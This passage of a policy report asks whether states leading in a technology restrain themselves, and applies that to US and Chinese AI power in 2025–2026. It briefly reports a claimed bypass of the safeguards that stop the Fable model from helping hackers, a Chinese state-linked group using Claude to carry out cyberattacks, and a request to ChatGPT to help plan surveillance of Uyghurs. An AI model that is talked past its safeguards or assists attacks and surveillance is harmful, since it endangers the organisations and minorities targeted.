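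The comparison has a selection problem. If a nuclear state's neighbours give in before it threatens them, a list of threats leaves out its easiest successes. Nuclear states may also demand more. Matthew Kroenig compared pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises and found that the side with more nuclear weapons got what it wanted in 54% of cases, and the side with fewer in 15%. But the sample is small, and the United States and the Soviet Union account for many of the crises. The safest conclusion is that having nuclear weapons does not by itself make other states obey.

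### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson compared the present with the years of the American nuclear monopoly.

1. The United States leads China in AI, and its government openly aims for dominance.
2. Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and combines serious flaws in widely used software, gave it a cyber capability that China would lack for at least six months.
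3. China can feel safe only if it trusts the United States to restrain itself, as Ferguson thinks Truman did.
4. Ferguson sees much less restraint in Washington today, so China might act first, most likely by taking control of the sea around Taiwan and of the island's chip factories.
5. The two countries should therefore agree on AI arms control now. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but China needs them because it is behind.

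Then as now, one country had a lead it did not expect to keep, its rival spied on it and worked to catch up, and neither side knew exactly what the other could do. But Ferguson himself calls the analogy imperfect, and the stockpile figures weaken his third step. Truman held back partly because he had only 13 bombs in 1947 and expected even a large attack to fail, so he is a doubtful example of self-restraint. Stalin did not act first either. He built his own bomb, kept a large army in Europe and tested American resolve in Berlin.

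Michael Horowitz had objected more generally to such comparisons in 2018, arguing that AI is closer to a general-purpose technology such as electricity than to a weapon. If so, arms control modelled on nuclear treaties would be hard to design, because inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles. This is a strong objection to Ferguson's remedy but a weaker one to his warning, because China might fear American hacking whatever other uses AI has.

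The most serious problem with comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that AI has no clear threshold of use. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, so everyone knows whether a state has used a nuclear weapon. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that this clear threshold helped to keep the peace, because "no nuclear weapons" is a simpler rule than any limit on their size or number. With AI, a government can read a rival's email, slow down a port for an afternoon or shut off a city's power, and then deny having done so. A taboo would be hard to establish against acts that nobody can see or clearly distinguish from ordinary spying.

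The same flexibility could make AI better than nuclear weapons at coercion. If nuclear threats fail because carrying them out would be far out of proportion to the dispute, a threat to use AI to disrupt one ministry for a day is much easier to believe. Supply would also be less of a constraint than it was for Truman. Each early bomb took months of work at enormous factories, whereas a government can run many copies of a model as soon as it has the chips.

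Civilian uses make it harder for a leading state to keep AI to itself. The McMahon Act could shut Britain out of American nuclear research because hardly anyone outside government needed plutonium. A similar law for AI would cut off foreign hospitals, banks and software companies that already pay for American models, and the companies that sell the models would object.

These companies also make their own decisions about who can use their models. In 1946 Congress gave a public commission ownership of the country's fissile material and control over its nuclear secrets. In 2026 Anthropic itself decided which organisations could use Mythos first and, as Ferguson reports, gave access to more than 50 of them, including several of its competitors. A president who wanted to use such a model against another country would need the company's cooperation or the power to compel it, whereas Truman did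 not need a company's agreement to use the bomb.

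## What leading states did with other powerful technologies

Like AI, and unlike nuclear weapons, steamships, drones and payment networks can be used flexibly. Leading states exploited some of these technologies heavily and shared others. Britain also spent sixty years suppressing the slave trade, which it had previously dominated.

### Steamships, quinine and machine guns

By one count, Europeans controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4% in 1914. *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to *Power over Peoples* (Headrick, 2010), traces much of this expansion to three advances. Steamboats could go up rivers that sailing ships could not enter, quinine protected soldiers against malaria, and new rifles and machine guns let small forces defeat large ones.

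Each advance was of limited use without the others. In the later eighteenth century, between 30% and 70% of European newcomers to the West African coast died in their first year, according to *The White Man's Grave*. In the 1820s, about 77% of the white soldiers stationed in West Africa died, and another 21% became invalids (Gillin 2018, *Science on the Niger*). In 1841 the British government sent three new steamships up the Niger with elaborate equipment to purify the air on board. The equipment did not prevent malaria, which does not come from bad air, and fever ended the expedition.

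Europeans began taking quinine to prevent malaria around 1850, as Macmillan's *Tools for Empire Building* notes, and could then move into the African interior. By the end of the century, they also had far better weapons than the African armies they fought. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with Maxim machine guns killed about 11,000 people and lost about 50.

Gillin objects that Headrick gives technology too large a role in driving events. Headrick does say that a technological lead allows its owner to use the technology against others but "does not oblige" it to, and he accepts that missionaries, merchants and generals had their own motives. But many of those motives were centuries old: Europeans had wanted African gold and converts since the 1400s, and they conquered most of the continent only after conquest became easy. Realists can explain this timing well because they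 expect opportunity to decide when states expand.

The weapons European states used also depended on whom they were fighting. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of an earlier article by Headrick, reports that Europeans used dum-dum bullets, which tear large holes in the body, against Africans and Asians but not against each other. The summary attributes this to racism, though fear of reprisals probably played a part too, since any European army could have fired the same bullets back. An international declaration of 1899 banned the bullets only in wars between its signatories. The summary makes the same claim about early machine guns, but this is weaker evidence of restraint because the European great powers hardly fought each other between 1871 and 1914, and all of them used machine guns in the war that began that year.

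The lead did not last. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery and defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896. After 1945, France, the Soviet Union and the United States all controlled the air but lost to insurgents on the ground. Headrick concludes that power over nature does not necessarily bring power over people.

### American wars after the Cold War

The Gulf War of 1991 showed how far American conventional forces were ahead of everyone else's. Monteiro counts four American wars against other states between 1990 and 2011, over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He compares this period with two earlier ones using "great-power years", each of which is one year in the life of one great power.

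| Period | Great powers | Share of great-power years at war | Wars per 100 great-power years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% | 4.2 |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% | 3.4 |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% | 18.2 |

The jump is partly arithmetic. Before 1945 there were about six great powers at a time. If each had been at war in 18% of years, independently of the others, at least one would have been at war in about 70% of years. The true figure was lower because their wars often overlapped, but the table does not show that the world as a whole became more violent after 1989.

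A fairer comparison looks at the United States alone. It was at war in Korea or Vietnam in 13 of the 44 Cold War years from 1946, or 30%. It was at war in 13 of the next 22 years, about twice the rate. The war in Afghanistan, which began after an attack on American soil, covers 11 of those 13 years. Other wars overlapped with it, so without Afghanistan the United States would still have been at war in 10 of the 22 years. Monteiro says the post-Cold War period is too short to test a theory about unipolarity.

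The choice of targets reveals more than the number of wars, because none of the four opponents had nuclear weapons or a great power willing to fight for it. In 2002 President George W. Bush called Iraq and North Korea part of an "axis of evil". In 2003 he invaded Iraq but opened talks with North Korea, whose artillery could hit the South Korean capital.

### Stuxnet and armed drones

Stuxnet, the worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, was an unusually advanced weapon for its time. It exploited four flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not know about, and for months Iranian engineers did not realise they were under attack. Iran could not respond with a similar attack at first, but it learned quickly. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks carried out on American banks between 2011 and 2013.

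The United States also had a much larger plan for Iran, called Nitro Zeus, The New York Times reported in 2016. The plan was to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and war broke out. The government shelved it after the 2015 nuclear agreement. This is close to the opening case, in which a state could black out a rival's cities. The United States most likely held back because it had got what it wanted by other means.

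The United States led most other countries in armed drones by roughly a decade. It first fired a missile from a drone in combat in October 2001, in Afghanistan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, counted about 430 American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, and estimated that they killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people, including at least 424 civilians.

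Pakistan is an apparent exception to the pattern of attacking only states that cannot retaliate, because it has nuclear weapons. But no Pakistani leader was going to risk a nuclear war over drone strikes on militants in border areas that the government barely controlled, and the government privately allowed many of the strikes while protesting in public. A weapon that does limited damage can therefore be used even against a state that could deter an invasion.

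In 2013 President Obama ruled that outside war zones, officials should approve a drone strike only with near certainty that it would kill no civilians. The rule was a real limit, but it was self-imposed, and his successor loosened it. The United States also refused to sell armed drones to most of its allies. China then sold its own to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so the main effect of the refusal was that American companies lost customers.

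### Watching the traffic and cutting rivals off

A state can also dominate others through networks that everyone uses. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global networks tend to develop a few large hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. Companies build the hubs to save money, but a state with hubs in its territory can then exploit them in two ways.

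- With the *panopticon effect*, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch every inmate, the state reads the information that passes through the hub.
- With the *chokepoint effect*, it cuts others off from the hub or threatens to.

To do either, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can force its operators to obey.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 an international body against money laundering asked for its records, and SWIFT refused. It continued to resist government requests until after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US Treasury issued legally binding demands for the data. These were hard for SWIFT to refuse because it had a second data centre in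 Virginia. The Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorists' money, and newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. European governments protested but mostly accepted the programme because Washington shared its findings.

Cutting countries off from SWIFT required more cooperation. In 2012 the US Senate threatened sanctions against SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks, and the European Union then ordered it to disconnect many of them. Farrell and Newman doubt that either the United States or the European Union could easily have done this alone. Reconnecting the banks became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear talks. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement and demanded that Iranian banks be cut off again. SWIFT disconnected the main ones despite the European Union's objections.

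Liberal order theorists could point to 2012 as a case in which allies had a real say. By 2018 allies had much less say. SWIFT was still based in Belgium and European governments opposed the policy, but the United States had enough influence over the banks that own and use SWIFT to prevail.

The United States used the internet for extensive surveillance but rarely cut off access to it. About 97% of internet traffic between continents runs through some 300 cables, and much of the world's data passes through American companies. After 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, obtained records from technology companies through a programme called PRISM and copied data in bulk from telephone companies' cables. Michael Hayden, a former head of the agency, called this "a home game for us".

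Farrell and Newman give two reasons why Washington did not also use the internet as a chokepoint. First, several presidents thought an open internet spread democracy and helped American companies, so closing it would have hurt the United States. They created exceptions to the sanctions on Iran so that technology companies could keep serving Iranians. Second, the government had little legal power to order internet companies to exclude foreigners. Only the second reason is a legal limit, since the first is that the United States had nothing to gain. Neither stopped the government's secret surveillance, which did the companies little harm until Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed it in 2013.

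In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The advantage can shrink with use. When Western governments considered cutting Russia off from SWIFT after it seized Crimea in 2014, Russia's prime minister threatened a response "without limits", and they did not go ahead. Russia began building its own payment system. After the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union disconnected seven Russian banks but at first spared two large banks that handled energy payments.

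### Britain and the slave trade

In the years before 1807, British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament then banned the British slave trade, and until 1867 Britain tried to stop other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that about 5,000 British people died in this campaign, mostly from disease, and that it cost Britain 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. For comparison, rich countries' development aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996.

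Britain spent only 0.05% of its national income on the navy, courts and diplomacy it used against the slave trade. Most of the cost was business that Britain gave up, including 0.55% from the slave trade and 0.54% from lower exports to its sugar colonies. These estimates of lost business depend on what Britain would have earned if it had carried on, which nobody can know exactly. But Britons at the time knew they were paying. The £20 million that Parliament gave slave owners in 1833, when it freed the slaves in Britain's colonies, was a shocking sum to a country already deep in debt.

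Britain's decision to give up its own slave trade is the clearest example of self-restraint among these cases, because the trade was profitable and no other state could have punished Britain for continuing it. Suppressing other countries' trade was coercion for a moral purpose, and Britain chose its targets much as a realist would expect, using force against weaker states. In 1839 Parliament told the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there. But when France objected to searches, Britain suspended them in 1845, and it backed down before the United States in 1841 and 1858.

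The patrols achieved less than their reputation suggests. At the peak, over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet took part, and the patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people in total, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, slavers shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone. The trade fell sharply only after Brazil, under attack from the British navy, began enforcing a ban on slave imports in 1850.

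Neither realist nor liberal theory explains why Britain started its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Britain gained no wealth or power from it, and often acted against international law, which protected merchant ships from searches in peacetime. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the campaign to domestic politics. Protestants outside the Church of England, known as Dissenters, saw slavery as part of a wider corruption at home for which God would punish the nation. They made up about 21% of the electorate after 1832, and the two main parties were usually between 4 and 16 percentage points apart, so any government that ignored them risked losing power.

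The case still fits Waltz's view that an unbalanced power follows its internal impulses. The impulse here was humane, but Portugal and Brazil had no more say in it than if it had been selfish.

### Germ weapons and satellite navigation

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The American programme was probably the most advanced in the world, and large trials in the Pacific had suggested that the weapons would work. But everyone, including Americans, was vulnerable to such weapons.

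In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker describes several reasons for Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons. They were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter or punish an attack. Germ weapons were also cheap, so an American programme would show poorer countries how to build their own weapons of mass destruction. Protests against chemical weapons, which had grown after a nerve agent killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968, gave Nixon a political reason to act. The United States therefore gave up a real capability that it had little use for and that would have helped its weaker rivals most.

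The Soviet response shows that one state's restraint may not lead a rival to follow. Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons but had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Nixon's promise to give up biological weapons was sincere, but Soviet officials had no way to check it, and many did not believe it. Several Soviet scientists said later that they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

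The United States was more generous with the Global Positioning System (GPS). Its military built the system and made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. On 1 May 2000 President Clinton ended this practice, and civilian receivers everywhere became about ten times more accurate. The only rival system, Russia's GLONASS, had lost most of its satellites, so competition did not force the decision.

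But the United States gave up little of military value. Ground stations could already correct most of the error, and the armed forces had learned to jam the civilian signal in one region without affecting it elsewhere. American companies also wanted to sell more receivers. Europe still built its own system, Galileo, partly because it did not want to depend on a signal that the American military controlled. A state that can switch off a public good like this could threaten to do so.

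### When leading states held back

Each technology has uses and limits, so for each one the table lists something the leader could have done but did not. The reasons are the four given at the start of the report. Some of the judgements are debatable.

| Case | What the leader held back from | Main reason | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial conquest | Firing dum-dum bullets at Europeans | Deterrence | Thought it wrong, but only against Europeans |
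| American wars, 1990–2011 | Attacking nuclear-armed states | Deterrence | Little to gain |
| Stuxnet | Disabling Iran's power grid | Little to gain after the 2015 agreement | Deterrence |
| Armed drones | Strikes likely to kill civilians, after 2013 | A rule, which the president set himself | Thought it wrong; damage to reputation |
| Payment networks | Cutting off Russian banks in 2014 | Deterrence | Allies had to agree |
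| Internet | Cutting rivals off | Little to gain | Weak legal powers |
| Slave trade | Continuing its own trade | Thought it wrong | An act of Parliament |
| Germ weapons | Keeping and using them | Little to gain | Thought them wrong |
| GPS | Keeping the civilian signal inaccurate | Little to gain | None clear |

In seven of the nine cases, the main reason is one that a purely selfish state would share. This favours realism, though less strongly than it seems. Leaders often thought they had little to gain because they expected to earn more from open markets and willing partners. Liberals also say a sensible leader would think this way.

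The threat of retaliation explains restraint in open uses of force much better than in secret acts, because the victim of a secret act may not know there is anything to retaliate against. The United States did not invade states with nuclear weapons, but it spied on all of them and on its allies. In 2013 German officials learned that the NSA had apparently listened to Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. The belief that leading states exploit only the weak is therefore true of bombing and invasion but not of surveillance.

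Domestic demand for restraint was rare, but nothing else led states to restrain themselves when doing so required great sacrifice. Such demand also tends to protect the people who make it. After Snowden's revelations, Congress passed a law limiting the government's access to Americans' data, while foreigners got a presidential directive that a later president could withdraw. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that a country will make great sacrifices for the good of foreigners only when the cause is part of a struggle over its own society.

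Employees can be another domestic check when companies own the technology. In 2018 Google's staff pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company did. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) finds some evidence that such companies now do more military work with less resistance.

Leading states were also more willing to use force when they expected to lose few soldiers, even if that expectation proved wrong. In Kosovo, NATO flew for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq eventually killed nearly 7,000 American soldiers, but few officials had predicted this when the wars began. Concern about casualties also limits humanitarian missions. The United States withdrew from Somalia, where it was protecting food aid, after 18 of its soldiers died in one battle.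 If AI allowed states to intervene abroad while losing fewer soldiers, it would probably lead to more rescues as well as more attacks.

### What the record leaves out

Nine cases are too few to show how often leading states restrain themselves, especially when they were chosen to include both restraint and the lack of it. Almost all concern Britain or the United States, which had elections and a free press, although few Britons could vote in 1807. They are therefore weak evidence of how an autocracy with a similar lead would behave. The secret Soviet germ weapons programme suggests that it might show little restraint, but that is one case, and the Soviet Union did not think it was ahead.

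Britain's campaign against the slave trade shows that costly restraint is possible, but not that it is likely. The case is especially easy to overrate because Kaufmann and Pape chose it as the most expensive moral effort in modern history, and they found no other case that clearly met their definition of costly moral action.

A harder problem is that decisions not to act leave few traces. Two American examples became public only through leaks. In 2009 the New York Times reported that officials had planned a cyber-attack in 2003 to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts, but dropped the plan for fear of damaging banks across the Middle East and Europe. In 2011 it reported that officials had considered hacking Libya's air defences. They decided against it partly because Russia or China might treat it as a precedent, and partly because they doubted the attack could be ready in time.

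Historical records can overstate how often governments use a weapon if refusals are less likely to be recorded than uses. For example, if a government uses a weapon on 20 of 100 opportunities, and historians learn of 90% of the uses but only 10% of the refusals, they will know of 18 uses and 8 refusals. The government will appear to have used the weapon 69% of the time instead of 20%. Secrecy can have the opposite effect by hiding uses. The United States began secretly obtaining SWIFT's records in 2001, but until this became public in 2006, an observer would have concluded that it was leaving them alone.

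### Which cases resemble AI most

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, published by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that AGI belongs with information technologies such as the internet, radio and automation rather than with weapons. It would have military effects only through other systems, such as fighter jets or an enemy's water plants. The classification matters because states have controlled information technologies much less strictly than weapons. Treaties and inspections limit nuclear and chemical weapons, while cyber operations face only voluntary norms and no international agreement restricts automation.

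The comparison is persuasive for hacking, spying and propaganda, but less persuasive for an AI that designs new weapons, because governments could see and count those weapons. Dumbacher's categories also don't separate the technologies cleanly. Autonomous weapons are listed as a physical technology, but the only control listed for them is a political declaration.

If Dumbacher is right, payment networks and internet surveillance are better guides than the atomic bomb to how a state would first use a lead in AI. In both cases, private organisations built something that people around the world wanted, and the government made use of it later. Foreign companies that send their documents and software to American AI models create the same opportunity for surveillance, and their suppliers could also cut them off. A private operator's independence can end quickly. SWIFT refused government requests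 for nine years, then gave way within weeks or months of a national emergency.

A cut-off might work less well for AI than it did for payments. A bank can't easily leave SWIFT, because every other bank uses it, whereas a company can replace one AI model with another that is nearly as good. Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who notes that China's freely available models already have customers abroad. Each American threat to withhold AI would send more customers to China, as the refusal to sell drones did. Customers would lose this protection against a cut-off if the American lead grew so large that the alternatives were no longer good enough.

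The colonial cases become more relevant as a state's lead in AI grows, because they involve the widest gaps in power. They also suggest that a technological lead can stay harmless for years until a second technology makes it dangerous. Steamships did little to help Europeans conquer West Africa until they had quinine against malaria. For AI, the second technology might be robot factories that can quickly build what the models design.

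## How the United States and China are using AI power now

The United States led in AI in 2025 and 2026, but it and China could still do each other serious harm. Their conduct can therefore show how a leading state treats rivals, allies and rules while others can still resist, but not how a state with a decisive strategic advantage would behave.

Realist predictions depend on whether the dominant power thinks its lead is safe or fading, and American officials have suggested both. President Trump told the news site Axios in mid-2026 that "we are leading everybody by a lot", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A year earlier, his government had described a "race to achieve global dominance". Both statements can be true if the American lead is safe over Europe but not over China. Realists would then expect Washington to consult its allies less and tighten its controls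 on China. Liberal order theorists would expect it to give allies a say and access to AI that it could not easily withdraw.

### What Washington says it wants

The phrase about global dominance comes from *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. That month Trump also signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for a particular country or region, and the government supports the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and insurance. The Biden administration had relied more on restriction. In January 2025 it proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power, which angered allies and which Trump later withdrew, according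 to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025).

Both schools expect a leading state to sell AI to its friends, so the terms matter more than the sales. Under the order, companies must explain who will own and run the data centres, but buyers get no guaranteed control over them and no vote on American policy. Under the plan, officials also want allies to copy American export controls. They would threaten tariffs against those that sell China what American companies may not, and would use a rule that applies American law to foreign goods made with American technology. This is close to how Gilpin expected a dominant state to write rules.

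The administration set out its wider aims in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published that December. In it, the administration rejects "global domination" for the United States and promises to prevent other countries from achieving it. It wants American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to lead the world. Countries that do more for security in their own regions and align their export controls with American ones may get better trade terms and shared technology. In the Western Hemisphere, it wants exclusive contracts for American companies, especially from the countries that depend most on the United States.

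The historian Robert Kagan argued in The Atlantic in January 2026 that this strategy made the end of the American-led liberal order official. Kagan thinks the United States could still sustain the order but no longer wants to. If he is right, the change is hard to explain with Ikenberry's theory, because Ikenberry expected institutions to become difficult to leave. The change also fits Gilpin's theory poorly, since he expected leading states to cut their commitments when they could no longer afford them. It fits better with Waltz's claim that domestic impulses guide a state whose power no other state balances.

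Kagan's conclusion is too strong if it means the end of alliances. The administration lists alliances among America's main assets and wants to combine America's $30 trillion economy with its allies' economies, which together total $35 trillion. But it offers allies an exchange of favours, without the limits on American power that Ikenberry's bargain requires.

### Whether allies get the best models

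The US government restricted its allies' access to leading American models at least twice in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping hackers. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer,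 2026) mentions another single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The government did not publish its order, so its motives remain uncertain.

Two weeks later the department allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June but kept the power to restore them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the department had not previously treated access to a model as an export. Washington therefore claims a power over AI companies that Farrell and Newman thought it lacked over internet companies, although the legal basis is new and unsettled.

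The second restriction affected Britain. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An official said this was "because they're American companies," according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but the institute had already tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

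The restrictions resemble the McMahon Act, which shut Britain out of American nuclear research, but they lasted weeks instead of 12 years. Realists can explain why the United States put itself first when it was far ahead of its allies, but less clearly why it then relented, since no ally had caught up. Liberals could credit the allies' complaints, but the public record does not show that these changed anyone's mind. The June order also cut off American customers, which gave Washington a selfish reason to end it.

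The public record also does not show that Washington traded access to a leading model for a particular concession. The European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for the AI industry, in late June, while the controls were still in force. They had their own reasons to want secure supplies, though the timing looks suspicious. The EU's cybersecurity agency later obtained access to Mythos 5 (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026).

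Even a brief restriction can make allies look for alternatives. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". An official from the United Arab Emirates asked that trusted partners help set the controls. Ikenberry would advise Washington to agree, because allies have less reason to escape rules they helped write.

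### Selling chips to China

Realists would find it hard to explain why a leading state would knowingly help a dangerous rival catch up. The United States appeared to do this in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. American controls had kept the most advanced AI chips out of China since 2022.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions the US government placed on H200 sales to China in January. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and the US never allowed China to buy the generation in between.

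The decision has at least three explanations. The first is that selling older chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Realists can accept this reasoning, but the sales are risky because the same chips also help Chinese developers train better models.

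The second explanation is deterrence. In October 2025 China announced controls on rare earths, metals needed to make magnets, weapons and chip-making machines. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea later that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. American officials had just seen how much a trade war could hurt when they approved H200 sales to China, but no public record shows that this determined their decision.

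The third explanation is lobbying. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes the decision as a sign of Huang's close relationship with Trump. Structural realism does not account for a company changing its government's mind. Liberalism does, but Nvidia's success is not evidence that the United States accepted limits on its power. Lobbying is the best supported of the three explanations, and it probably worked partly because Huang could present Nvidia's interest as the national interest.

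In November 2026 Washington tightened its policy again, barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers over the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The next day Nvidia said it had stopped sending H200s and similar chips to China, without explaining why. The tightening is what realists expect when a lead is fading. But Washington had loosened its controls in January, and that reversal does not fit Waltz's expectation that a state's policy becomes steadier when a serious rival appears.

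### American military and intelligence use

The Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Venezuela had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for it, so the target fits the realist pattern. The raid is weak evidence about AI, because the public does not know what Claude did and the United States could have carried out such a raid without it.

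The government wants few limits on this kind of use. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes how the government proposed contract terms that would let it use AI for any lawful purpose, including warfare, while it restricted foreigners' access to the best models. Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, recounts how the Pentagon's demand for such terms led to a dispute with Anthropic. The administration also says in the National Security Strategy that its ties with private companies support offensive cyber operations. Intelligence agencies rarely reveal such operations, so the public record probably understates how much they use AI.

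### China's offer to share

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". In the speech, officially published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), he praised open-source technology and welcomed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. He also opposed "overstretching" national security and putting one country's security above others'. He did not name the United States, but DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes the conference as a chance for Beijing to offer the world an alternative way to develop AI.

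Xi said China would give developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up AI centres with six regional organisations, and help 30 countries use its weather-warning system. If China divided the places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, each would get seven or eight a year. This help is useful, but it costs China little and gives other countries no say over China's most powerful AI.

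Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more substantial contribution. China calls AI an international public good in its *Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025). A downloadable model comes closer to that description than one that runs only in its developer's data centres. A Kenyan hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to it for 18 days in June 2026, whereas neither Beijing nor Washington could have switched off a Chinese model that the hospital had downloaded.

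Releasing a model therefore limits China's power over the model's users, whatever the motive. But companies make most of these decisions, and a company that is behind has good reasons to give its models away. Doing so attracts users who would not pay the leader's prices and makes it harder for the leader to charge those prices. Beijing benefits too, because free alternatives weaken American threats to withhold AI. American companies have also released open-weight models, and the Action Plan encourages them to do so.

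Looking at fields in which China leads helps distinguish principle from self-interest. China dominates rare-earth processing, and behaves there much as the United States does with chips. Under its October 2025 controls, foreign companies would have needed Beijing's permission to export many goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Three months earlier, China had restricted exports of technology for making battery materials, another industry it dominates. Meanwhile, the American government complains in its National Security Strategy about threats to its supply of rare earths.

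Each country therefore favours open access to the materials and technologies it lacks and controls on those it dominates. This supports the view that China's talk of sharing mostly reflects its weaker position in AI, though the evidence covers only a few materials and technologies. Chinese officials may also sincerely believe that American dominance is unfair. A better test would be whether Chinese developers kept giving away their best models if they took the lead.

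### Why China refuses American chips

China restricted imports of H200 chips even after Washington had approved the sales, an unusual choice for a country short of computing power. In November 2026, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

Beijing gave up computing power in the short term to build its own chip industry and make itself harder to coerce later. Realists expect states to worry about depending on foreign chips, and the American rules of November 2026 showed that the worry was reasonable. But protecting domestic manufacturers is also ordinary industrial policy, which a government with no fear of the United States might adopt to create jobs or please local companies.

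### Chinese surveillance, spying and military AI

The Chinese state's use of AI looks much less generous than Xi's speech. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with police records. Realism and liberal order theory explain little about how a state treats its own people. The Communist Party's fear of losing power is a better explanation, both for this use of AI and for Beijing's requirement that models pass political checks before companies release them to the public.

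China has also used American AI against foreigners. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Spying spread further than open force, as it did with American surveillance of the internet.

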